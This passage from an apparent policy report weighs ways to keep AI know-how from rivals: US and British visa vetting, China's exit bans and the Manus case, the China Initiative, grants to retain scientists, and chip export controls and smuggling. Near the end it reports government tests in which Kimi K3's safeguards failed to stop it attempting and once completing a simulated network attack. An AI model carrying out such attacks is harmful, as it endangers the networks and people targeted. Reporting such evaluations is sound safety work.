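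Visa vetting screens people before a lab or university has taught them anything. Under a 2020 presidential proclamation, the United States refuses student and exchange visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to organisations that support China's "military-civil fusion", its policy of using civilian research for military purposes. Undergraduates are exempt. CSET estimated in 2021 that the rule would keep out 3,000 to 5,000 graduate students a year. The government has not published a full list of the organisations, so applicants may not know that their former university is on it.

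Other US visa measures have little to do with protecting secrets. A September 2025 proclamation put a $100,000 fee on many new applications for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. The fee makes foreign recruits more expensive regardless of what they know or where they come from.

Britain checks the subject of the research as well as the person. The Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which dates from 2007, requires many foreigners to get a certificate from the Foreign Office before they apply for a visa for postgraduate study in fields that could help weapons programmes. These fields include parts of computer science. In 2021 the government extended the scheme to researchers. Citizens of the EU, the United States, Japan and several other countries are exempt. The Guardian reported that officials refused 1,104 people in 2022, compared with 128 in 2020 and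 13 in 2016.

The British scheme is more precise than a ban on a nationality, because officials may refuse an applicant for one project but allow them to work on another. But it depends on a description of the research written before the work starts. A doctoral student may be cleared to study efficient algorithms, and three years later the work may have become useful for training large models.

Visa limits are also badly timed for protecting know-how. A student refused entry has not yet learned anything from the country's labs and may study in Canada or stay in Beijing instead, but a researcher who loses a visa after four years at a frontier lab takes home a great deal of know-how. A government worried about leaks should therefore be most careful about refusing to renew the visas of researchers already working at such labs.

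The United States made this mistake with Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 officials accused Qian of communist sympathies and withdrew his clearance. They then kept him in the country until 1955, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date, before letting him leave for China. His general skill clearly survived the delay, because he went on to lead China's missile programme.

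### China's travel approvals

China has gone further than the United States or Britain in stopping its own specialists from leaving. It has long limited foreign travel by managers of state companies and scientists in sensitive fields. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported that people doing advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to go abroad.

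By September, the authorities had extended the requirement to some families. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, an article for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, relays a further Bloomberg report that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, including founders of well-known start-ups, need approval even for short trips. The requirement isn't a complete travel ban, and it is unclear whether it covers the families of all restricted staff. But a specialist whose children have to stay behind is much less likely to take a job abroad.

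Both reports rely on anonymous sources, and the government has published no list of restricted people or criteria for approval. A young researcher therefore can't easily predict whether they would lose the right to travel if promoted.

### The Manus case

The best-documented use of a travel ban against AI specialists involved Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in China in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 it became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026). Meta bought it that December for about $2 billion.

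In March 2026 China's economic planning agency summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Both lived in Singapore. According to Bloomberg Government's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026), officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and told them they could not leave China. They could still travel within the country (Reuters' *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country* (2026)).

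China blocked Meta's purchase of Manus in April, and by August Meta was preparing to undo the deal completely. Manus told users that it would delete some of the data they had generated since the purchase. In September it became independent again under its founders (TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026)).

The case was a success for Beijing in the narrow sense that a US company lost a team it had already paid for. The travel ban gave officials leverage over a Singapore company, which they would have lacked if its founders had stayed in Singapore. But Meta owned Manus for almost three months before officials summoned the founders, and Meta's engineers keep what they learned from their new colleagues in that time.

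The case also gives other founders a reason to leave China earlier and to decline invitations to come back for meetings. If they do, China will lose people it might have kept.

### The exit rules of September 2026

Four months after the Manus ban, Premier Li Qiang signed a regulation on leaving and entering China (Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026)). It took effect on 15 September, and many of its 19 articles cover ordinary matters such as travel warnings and visa agents.

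Article 4 is the important one for know-how. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), which gives the Chinese text with a translation, shows three grounds for stopping a Chinese citizen from leaving:

- a penalty of detention for illegal border crossing or for obtaining travel documents by fraud, with a ban of six months to three years;
- unlawful acts abroad that endanger national security, with a ban of the same length;
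- a breach of export control, technology trade or other rules that may endanger industrial or technological security, with no stated limit on the length of the ban.

The Commerce Ministry or another central government department can impose a ban on the third ground without going to court. Article 6 requires officials to give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Since technology bans are by definition about security, that exception could apply to many of them, and a researcher might learn of a ban only at the airport.

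Specialists disagree about how broad the power is. *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), a note from CISTEC, Japan's main advisory body on export controls, links Article 4 to the Manus ban. It describes the article as a clear legal basis for stopping people who may threaten national security, even if they have not broken a specific law such as the export rules. The lawyers Song and Guan (2026) take the narrower view that the technology ground applies only to someone who has committed a violation, and that officials can't use it against a person merely because of their occupation or employer.

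The text supports the narrower reading, because the sentence on technology begins with a citizen who "violates" certain rules. But the words "or other regulations" could cover the foreign investment rules at issue in the Manus case. Under the narrow reading, the regulation also does not account for the approvals that Alibaba and DeepSeek staff reportedly need, since those depend on a person's job rather than on any violation. Article 4 does not mention spouses or children either. The restrictions on staff and their families must therefore have some other legal basis, or none that the government has made public.

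Song and Guan still advise AI and chip companies to keep written records of what travelling engineers may discuss, and to conduct a legal review before anyone joins a foreign competitor or a core team moves abroad. They warn that a conversation can count as a transfer of technology, as it can under US law. China's internet regulator has tried to reassure the public that the rules do not affect people with legitimate reasons to travel, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026).

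An exit ban protects tacit knowledge better than almost any other measure, because it keeps the person who holds that knowledge in the country. It is less useful for algorithmic secrets, since a researcher in Hangzhou can explain a short insight on an encrypted call. It is also the harshest measure in this field. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which China has signed but not ratified, gives everyone the right to leave any country and allows exceptions for national security only when they are necessary.

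US courts would probably stop Congress from copying the Chinese system. In *Aptheker v. Secretary of State* (1964), the Supreme Court struck down a law that denied passports to members of communist organisations. The Court let the government revoke Philip Agee's passport in *Haig v. Agee* (1981), but Agee was a former CIA officer who was exposing the agency's personnel abroad, which is not comparable to an engineer wanting to work in Shanghai.

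### How many people exclusion would affect

Any US measure that drives away foreign researchers would affect most of the field. Just Security cites a CSET finding that, as of July 2023, about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. That figure includes naturalized citizens as well as recent arrivals, so the share who need a visa or count as foreign nationals under export law must be smaller.

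MacroPolo, a think tank, tracked who wrote papers at leading AI conferences, using the country where each person took a first degree as a stand-in for nationality. By this measure, Just Security reports, 38 percent of authors at NeurIPS 2024 and similar conferences came from China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. The method counts a Chinese citizen who went to college in Boston as American. It also misses people who don't publish, and as frontier labs hold back more papers, it misses more of the people who know the most valuable secrets.

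*In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a New York Times article carried by The Straits Times, reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one in China "made the opposite journey". The ratio more likely compares Chinese researchers in the United States with Americans in China than with Chinese researchers who went home, because the article is about China's trouble attracting foreigners. It is good evidence of which country is more attractive but not much help in estimating how many Chinese researchers return.

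Following individuals is a better way to find that out. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, used conference papers to identify 100 leading Chinese AI researchers working at US institutions in 2019, then checked where they were in 2025. Eighty-seven were still at US institutions. The sample is small and consists of people who were already successful, but it suggests that most of the know-how Chinese researchers acquire in the United States stays there.

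Some AI researchers do take experience gained in the US back to China. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution used publication records to trace the careers of about 200 authors of DeepSeek's papers. Roughly a quarter had been affiliated with a US institution at some point, while more than half had never studied or worked outside China. Supporters of limits can cite the quarter with US ties, but the majority's careers show that China can now train frontier researchers at home, so closing US universities to Chinese students would not deprive Chinese labs of staff.

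### What the China Initiative did to scientists

The China Initiative, which the US Justice Department ran from November 2018 to February 2022, is the closest thing to a test of exclusion. It began as a campaign against economic espionage, but many of its cases against academics alleged undisclosed links to Chinese institutions rather than theft of secrets. MIT Technology Review identified 77 cases by the end of 2021. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter of all defendants had been convicted. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, and a judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee.

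In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent with tenured or tenure-track posts at US universities. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. The true shares could be lower, because a group that campaigns for Asian American scholars helped run the survey and frightened scientists may have been more likely to reply. Many of those who had thought about leaving may also stay.

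The same team looked for actual departures in a large database of scientific papers. They identified scientists of Chinese descent by name and counted a move when a scientist's later papers gave an address in another country. Departures rose by about 75 percent after the initiative began, and two-thirds of those who left went to China. The method can mistake a visiting post for a move, and the data end in 2021, when the pandemic and better funding in China also gave people reasons to go.

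Ruixue Jia and colleagues (2024) studied the National Institutes of Health's investigations of foreign ties, which overlapped with the initiative. They followed more than 113,000 US scientists from 2010 to 2021, comparing those who had collaborated with scientists in China with those who had collaborated with scientists in other countries. After the investigations began in 2018, the scientists with Chinese partners became less productive relative to the others, especially when Jia and colleagues gave more weight to influential papers. Because both groups had foreign partners, the comparison removes some of the pandemic's effect, though travel to China stopped for longer than travel to most places.

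None of this evidence is about AI labs, where pay is higher and most work was never open to foreign partners. But the initiative did push know-how towards China, which it was meant to prevent. Its supporters would need to show that it prevented more leaks than it caused, which is difficult with so few convictions for stealing secrets.

### The argument over nationality

Some politicians want to exclude Chinese nationals from sensitive AI work altogether. The Washington Times (2026) reported that in January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton and 10 other Republicans urged the energy secretary to remove thousands of them from US energy laboratories to protect the Genesis Mission, the government's AI research programme. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Senate Hearing 119-45* covered the same concern about the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories. According to Just Security,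 administration officials also considered barring foreign staff at private labs from frontier models, but dropped the idea after the industry objected. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic briefly had the same effect as such a ban.

One argument for such limits is that the Chinese government can put pressure even on researchers who don't want to help it. A 2017 law requires Chinese citizens to assist their country's intelligence work, and an honest engineer abroad may have parents in China whom officials can threaten. Chinese officials summoned the Manus founders, who were living abroad, and then did not let them leave. They could do the same to a lab employee who visits family in China. Nationality is also easier to check than foreign contacts, which reviewers learn about largely from what the employee admits.

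Opponents of excluding staff by nationality reply that citizenship is a poor predictor of who will leak. Chenguang Gong, who took missile-detection files, was a US citizen. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist born in the United States, was convicted of lying about his ties to a Chinese recruitment programme, and in 2025 took a research post in Shenzhen. Exclusion also makes the people it removes available for China to recruit.

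Even if the supporters are right about the added risk, exclusion may not be the best way to reduce it. Suppose 200 people know a secret, including 40 Chinese nationals, each of whom is three times as likely to leak it as anyone else. Removing all 40 would cut the expected number of leaks by 43 percent. Limiting the secret to the 20 people who need it most, whatever their nationality, would cut that number by 90 percent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a lab should first decide who needs to know the secret.

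Nationality still matters because employees can be pressured through their relatives, and those with family in China are more exposed to this. An employer can take that risk into account for the few jobs with the most dangerous access. It can also help the employee, for example by lending a clean laptop for trips home and agreeing on whom to call if officials ask questions. Strict limits are easier to justify for secret government work, much of which requires a clearance that foreigners rarely get.

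### Paying Russian weapons scientists to stay

Governments can also give specialists a reason to turn down offers. When the Soviet Union collapsed, thousands of weapons scientists went unpaid for months, and Western officials feared that Iran or North Korea would hire them. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research.

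Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber tested whether such help worked by surveying 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists for *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005). About a fifth said they would consider working in countries such as North Korea, Iran, Iraq or Syria. Scientists who had received Western grants were significantly less willing than those who had not, after allowing for other differences between them.

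The survey recorded what people said they would do, and a scientist who hopes for another Western grant has a reason to give a reassuring answer. Grant winners may also have been more successful or friendlier to the West before they received any money. Ball and Gerber could adjust for only some of this.

Ina Ganguli's *Saving Soviet Science* (2017) studied the effect of $500 grants that the financier George Soros funded for more than 28,000 Soviet scientists in the early 1990s. Each grant was roughly a year's pay for many of them. Scientists qualified if they had published enough papers in leading journals, so Ganguli could compare those just above the cutoff with similar scientists just below it. The grants more than doubled the recipients' output and made them more likely to stay in science. The study did not cover work for hostile states, but scientists with paid work at home have less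 need to look for it elsewhere.

Such programmes can miss their targets. In 2007 the GAO examined 97 projects in a related Energy Department programme and found that more than half of the scientists paid did not claim to have worked on weapons. Some institutes used the money to attract younger staff, so the programme was helping to maintain weapons institutes although it was meant to shrink the pool of weapons expertise.

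### What might keep AI specialists

The Russian grants worked because the scientists were poor. A grant of a few thousand dollars won't sway a frontier researcher who earns $2 million a year, and paying 1,000 such researchers their full salaries would cost $2 billion a year. A government can't outbid rival labs, and it has little reason to try when the rival is another domestic company.

China often pays researchers less than American labs do. In 2023 Reuters reported that Qiming, a Chinese programme that recruits scientists from abroad, typically offered signing bonuses of $420,000 to $700,000. That is a lot for a professor, but it would not tempt many senior people at OpenAI. A researcher who accepts probably also wants something else, such as their own laboratory, a life near ageing parents, or relief from being treated as a suspect.

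Approving permanent residence faster would be an inexpensive way to remove one reason specialists leave the United States. Chinese and Indian engineers can wait many years for it, and may have to leave the country if they lose their job in the meantime. Faster approval would also take these engineers outside the deemed-export rule. Critics could fairly call this a loophole, since permanent residence does not change anyone's family ties. A lab would therefore have to keep running its own checks on people in sensitive jobs.

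To keep specialists, labs can offer them time on large computing clusters, which few other employers can match, and permission to publish work that reveals little sensitive know-how. Zeki Data's researchers argue that Google DeepMind's publication rules made it less attractive to scientists. If they are right, allowing such publication would also help reverse that effect.

The June 2026 memorandum contains the beginnings of a government programme. It directs agencies to use special pay powers to hire AI specialists and to start building a reserve of outside experts who can help with national security problems. Joining the reserve could give someone between jobs paid work and a continuing tie to the country. As with the Russian programmes, officials would have to check that members had knowledge worth keeping.

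The Russian experience may become more relevant if AI systems take over much of the labs' research. Labs could then lay off engineers who still know how to run a large training job but no longer have competing American job offers. A modest research grant might again be enough to persuade them to stay.

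## Choosing between these measures and export controls

A government that already controls exports of AI chips has to judge what restrictions on people and their advice would add. Chip controls leave most researchers free to choose their jobs and colleagues, so the case for adding such restrictions depends on what chip controls miss. The table compares chip controls with the main alternatives.

| Measure | What triggers it | Whom it binds | Can anyone see a breach? | Does one failure undo it? | How long the effect lasts | Main costs |
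|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export control on chips | Shipping a listed chip | Exporters and resellers, including many abroad | Often, from shipping and data centre records | No | Years, until the rival can make enough chips | Lost US sales; delays for allies |
| Confidentiality terms and trade secret law | Disclosing or using a secret | People who signed; anyone who knowingly receives a stolen secret | Copied files often; remembered secrets rarely | Yes, for that secret | Until rivals find the secret | Lawsuits over general skill; start-ups afraid to hire |
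| Non-compete or garden leave | Joining a rival | Leavers, where the law allows it | Yes, because a new job is hard to hide | Yes, if the leavers share one secret | Months | Lost work; less innovation |
| Activity control | Helping a listed user or project | A state's citizens and residents | Jobs often; informal advice rarely | Partly: later help can stop, but lessons remain | As long as the rival needs help | Lost jobs and academic contacts; allies' experts may take the work |
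| Vetting and limits on access | Asking for access | Staff | Partly, from access logs | Yes, for a short secret | As long as the secret is useful | Suspicion of honest staff; slower research |
| Visa limits and exit bans | Crossing a border | Foreign researchers, or a state's own specialists | Yes | Yes for a short secret; no for a team's skill | Years, for tacit knowledge | Lost talent; loss of the freedom to leave |
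| Contracts with customers and data suppliers | Breaking the terms | The parties | Sometimes, from account records | No, because each breach yields only some data | Until the rival has its own data | Blocked legitimate uses; lost sales |

Governments could make chips easier to trace, but they can't put trackers on training methods. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* explains that chip smuggling continues mainly because officials can't track chips at scale. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require stronger tracking.

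The measures also differ in their effects on allies. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that the June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models cut off businesses and government users in allied countries without warning. It argues that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence, and advises smaller states to negotiate guaranteed access and keep open-weight models as a hedge. Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models, so a control that makes US suppliers look unreliable may send allied customers to the Chinese developers it was meant to hold back.

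### A smuggled chip and a leaked idea

Partial enforcement is useful against chip smuggling but nearly useless for protecting a short secret that many people know. If border officials stop seven of every ten equal shipments, the buyer ends up with 30 percent of the chips it ordered, and each chip can only be in one data centre at a time. Now suppose that ten people might each pass on a training method, and that a lab has an independent 70 percent chance of stopping each of them. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97 percent, and the first lab to receive the method can share it with every other lab for almost nothing.

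A leaked method is useless without chips and people who can use it. If it halves the compute needed for a given result, it is equivalent to doubling a developer's chips, which means 1,000 more for a developer that has 1,000 and a million more for one that has a million. Chip controls therefore limit how much a developer can gain from a leak, although leaks also make those controls less effective.

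*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had brought chips equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025. That was roughly a third of the country's AI computing power, which puts the total at about 2 million H100-equivalents. If every Chinese developer had learned a method that halved the compute it needed, the gain would have equalled another 2 million, three times as much as all the smuggled chips.

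This comparison overstates the leak's value. Gundlach and colleagues found that most individual improvements save less than half the compute and that the savings overlap. A better training method also doesn't reduce the compute needed to answer customers' questions. Chinese developers might have found the method themselves within months, while a smuggled chip can work for years.

Machines for making chips are even harder to copy than the chips. Companies in the United States, Europe and Japan create 89 percent of the value in that industry, according to American Action Forum. Flynn (2020) argued in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* that these machines were the best point of control because few firms could build them. A single company made a few dozen of the most important type each year, at $116 million apiece.

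Some know-how is similarly concentrated. Dagher reports that four US companies hold more than 75 percent of the market for custom AI training data, and that an AI researcher who visited most of the leading Chinese labs in spring 2026 found "almost no data industry" comparable to the American one. A Chinese lab can copy a dataset it has bought, but not the supplier's experience in managing hundreds of experts and checking their work. A control on that service would resemble a control on chipmaking machines more than an attempt to keep one sentence secret.

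### Evidence on computing power

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only about 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), published by Epoch AI, bases this estimate on satellite images. Cottier and Bye calculated how much electricity the buildings could use from the number and size of the cooling units, then assumed that Huawei had filled the buildings with the chips it was selling about four months earlier. They estimated the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early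 2028.

Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag behind Nvidia to US export controls. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each one is slower.

The gap looks smaller when measured by data centre capacity, which *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts at more than 24 gigawatts in China and 56 in the United States. But those totals include data centres that do no AI work, and Huawei's chips do less computing than Nvidia's for the same electricity.

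*Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) describes a report that the Chinese developer Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt site that uses only Chinese chips, and has switched on part of it. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger's estimated power use of 170 megawatts. Both accounts could be right if most of the Z.ai site still lacks chips.

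Chinese chips can train large models. Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter model entirely on them (Fortune, 2026).

### Evidence on smuggling

The estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is very uncertain, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI combined two estimates to get it. It based the first, about 530,000, on public allegations, which add up to nearly 300,000, and adjusted for false claims and undetected cases. Its central assumption was that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, based partly on data about tax evasion and corporate fraud. For the second, about 700,000, it multiplied the estimated number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each handled, then added an allowance for chips that bypassed those sellers. If the top of the range is right, smugglers supplied most of China's AI computing power.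 Neither method counts chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a sham company. He has pleaded not guilty (Fortune, 2026). On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that computers containing its chips are being smuggled into China (Cirrone, 2026, *Huang believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China*).

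Legal sales could soon matter more than smuggling. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the US licensing policy of January 2026 could allow exports of up to a million chips to China. That is about twice as many as Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved in the previous two years.

### How close Chinese models have come

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, matched or beat the best US models on some tasks and trailed far behind on others. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*, it was the first Chinese model to lead a ranking of models by human preference for the web pages they code. But it solved only about 39 percent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of expert-level mathematics.

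The British and US government testing institutes found a wide gap in hacking ability between Kimi K3 and the most capable US models. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested whether models could build working attacks from 41 known software flaws. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code it chose on the target, while the most capable US models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. The testers had switched off some of the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability.

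Estimates of the overall gap range from nothing to about eight months:

- Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed US ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14.
- CAISI, the US institute, put DeepSeek's V4 model eight months behind in April 2026 (Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*).
- A British government study put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, NDTV reports.
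- The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed six months for that model and at least four. He also judged that Moonshot had partly distilled it from other models.
- Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) announced in its headline that the gap was gone.

The Axios headline relied heavily on user preference rankings, which measure how much people like a model's responses on everyday tasks. The estimates of several months use broader tests and are more credible. But a single release can change a gap measured in months, and none of these figures shows what caused the gap.

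### Why the evidence supports several readings

Supporters of chip controls can argue that China would have caught up or taken the lead without them. CFR, a New York think tank, wants the controls to stay and says Huawei could not reach half of Nvidia's output even if it increased production a hundredfold by 2027. Critics can reply that the developer of Kimi K3, with about 300 employees, came within months of the frontier anyway. According to The Decoder, a research firm had called Chinese labs "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier" a week before the model appeared.

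Neither side can point to a fair test, because Chinese developers have had smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad, training data from US suppliers and answers from US models. Their progress is evidence only about controls with large gaps. Tighter controls might have worked better, or they might have been impossible to enforce.

The two sides may also be measuring different things. A country with few chips can use them to build one excellent model but still be unable to serve as many users or run as many experiments as its rival. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, but Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model* reports that he also argues export controls slow the expansion of Chinese AI. These positions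 are compatible, and the evidence on computing power fits his claim about export controls well.

Export controls can also push a country to build its own industry. In Flynn's example, US controls stopped Intel from supplying chips for the Chinese supercomputer TaihuLight. China used its own chips instead, and the machine became the world's fastest within a year and a half. Flynn warned that controls on AI chips would have the same effect unless the United States first controlled the machines that make them. The United States has since restricted both the chips and the machines, which may explain why Huawei has not caught up as quickly.

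The small gap between US and Chinese models is equally ambiguous evidence on whether to control know-how. Limits on know-how could widen the gap if Chinese labs keep up with few chips by borrowing US methods, but would achieve little if they keep up because their own engineers are good at saving compute. There is evidence for both explanations. Moonshot and others distilled US models on a large scale, and Dagher cites an industry claim that simulated training environments from the US supplier Surge "played a huge part" in improving two Chinese models. But DeepSeek also developed some of its methods itself and took others from published research.

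A better test would be to cut off distillation and data sales while leaving chip supply unchanged, then see whether Chinese models fell behind. Washington and the US labs instead tightened limits on distillation and overseas computing power at about the same time.

### An engineer who leaves with a remembered recipe

Suppose an engineer at a California lab remembers an unpublished training recipe. She resigns without copying any files and joins a private AI company in Shanghai. The company is not on the Entity List, and she knows of no military customers.

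The lab's best chance to protect the recipe came before the employee resigned, when it decided who needed to know all of it. California law voids any non-compete she signed. Her confidentiality agreement and trade secret law still forbid her to pass on the recipe, but a judge can't keep her out of the new job merely because of what she knows, and the lab has no suspicious downloads to show the court. She doesn't need an export licence for the recipe, because it isn't required to make or use a listed item.

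If she is a US citizen, she is free to fly to Shanghai, but Section 744.6 still applies to her there, as it did to the consultant in Singapore. Suppose she finds out after a year that a military intelligence bureau is using the company's models. She has to stop the work that benefits the bureau, since BIS would normally refuse a licence. But the company keeps what she has already taught it. If the recipe's value halves every six months, the recipe lost three-quarters of its value during the year the company already had it.

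The Economic Espionage Act also covers what US citizens do abroad, so she could commit a crime by describing the recipe in Shanghai with the required intent. Prosecutors would have to find out about the conversation and prove it. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so the threat of prosecution matters mostly if she wants to return or still has a house or savings in the United States.

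If a lab employee is a Chinese national on a work visa, Section 744.6 applies to her only while she is in the United States. She would need a licence to advise a Chinese military intelligence bureau by video call from her flat in California, but she could join the bureau without one after moving to Shanghai. The lab also needed no deemed-export licence to teach her the recipe.

The Economic Espionage Act would cover her conduct in Shanghai only if an act furthering the crime took place in the United States, such as promising the recipe in a job interview in California. Her duties to the old lab continue, but the lab would struggle to enforce them in China.

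Immigration law offers little help. Refusing to renew her visa would have sent her to Shanghai sooner, and refusing to let her return would keep her out of reach of US courts. China might then restrict her travel, which would make the loss of her skill permanent. If she had become a US permanent resident, Section 744.6 and the espionage law would apply to her much as they do to a citizen, as long as she kept that status.

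The legal answer changes if her employer is on the Entity List, as Z.AI is. She would then normally need a licence to share the recipe whatever her nationality, because that restriction applies to US technology regardless of who shares it. The US government would still have trouble finding out about the conversation or punishing a Chinese citizen in China for it.

Chip controls are the only US measure that still limits a company after it has learned a lab's training recipe by hiring one of its researchers, whatever her nationality. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about three months on 30,000 H100s and nine months on 10,000. If the recipe halves the compute needed, a company with 10,000 chips can finish in four and a half months, which makes up three-quarters of the six-month delay caused by having fewer chips. The researcher's old lab, using the same recipe on 30,000 chips, needs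 about six weeks and is still three times as fast.

A new activity control could name the Shanghai company and require a licence for any help with large training runs. It would stop a law-abiding US citizen from taking the job, and the government could often detect a breach because it would know who employed her. It would not restrict the Chinese national after she returned to China. The lab would do better to limit who knows the recipe and give her good reasons to stay. Most of the Chinese researchers in the Carnegie Endowment's sample did stay.

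### Combinations for different aims

A lab that wants to keep a lead of some months should share each important result with only a few people, delay papers for up to six months and make its models harder to distill. Where the law allows, it can put a few departing employees on garden leave. It can also use contracts to stop data suppliers from reusing its task designs for competitors. Dagher reports that labs already pay four to five times the normal price for exclusive training environments.

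Chip controls add to the delay, and their effect recurs with each large training job. If a rival would discover a method in six months, perfect secrecy delays its use of that method by six months, once. In the example of the Shanghai company, the chip shortage adds six months to every training job of that size. A rival can shorten the delay from chip controls by training smaller models or renting chips abroad, but one successful theft won't end it. Long prison sentences and bans on whole nationalities are poor tools for delaying rivals, because they do lasting harm to protect secrets that soon lose their value.

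If the goal is to keep AI from one country's military, the rules should depend on the user. A government can combine end-user controls on chips with an activity control that covers all of that country's armed forces, as BIS proposed in 2024. Labs can add contract clauses against working for listed governments. Allies need similar rules, or their engineers can take the work that Americans refuse. Flynn thought that software, trained algorithms and data made for military purposes were useful targets for control, and that existing rules already covered them. Controlling only these would leave most civilian research unrestricted.

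Civilian buyers are the main weakness. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records to identify universities and research institutes as one likely route for restricted Nvidia chips. Some of these institutions may share chips or results with the Chinese army. The army can also download an open-weight model such as Kimi K3. A government can therefore hope to deny the army expert help, the best closed models and very large clusters, but not competent AI in general.

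Restrictions on where engineers work do little to prevent wide misuse by criminals who use a finished model. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been only about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the joint British and US tests. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated attack on a small company network with no active defenders, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Chip controls are also a weak barrier, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and users can rent the chips.

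To achieve this aim, developers should secure the weights of their most dangerous models and check who is using the riskiest functions. They should also keep secret any cheap technique that gives an ordinary model dangerous abilities. Governments, including China's, would need to agree on testing models before anyone publishes the weights, because a single release can make every other developer's restraint ineffective.

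Even then, secrecy mostly gives defenders more time. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-run attacks seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords. Four months is long enough to fix many of these if the people responsible for the software can use the closed models, or learn what those models have found, before attackers get an equally good open model.
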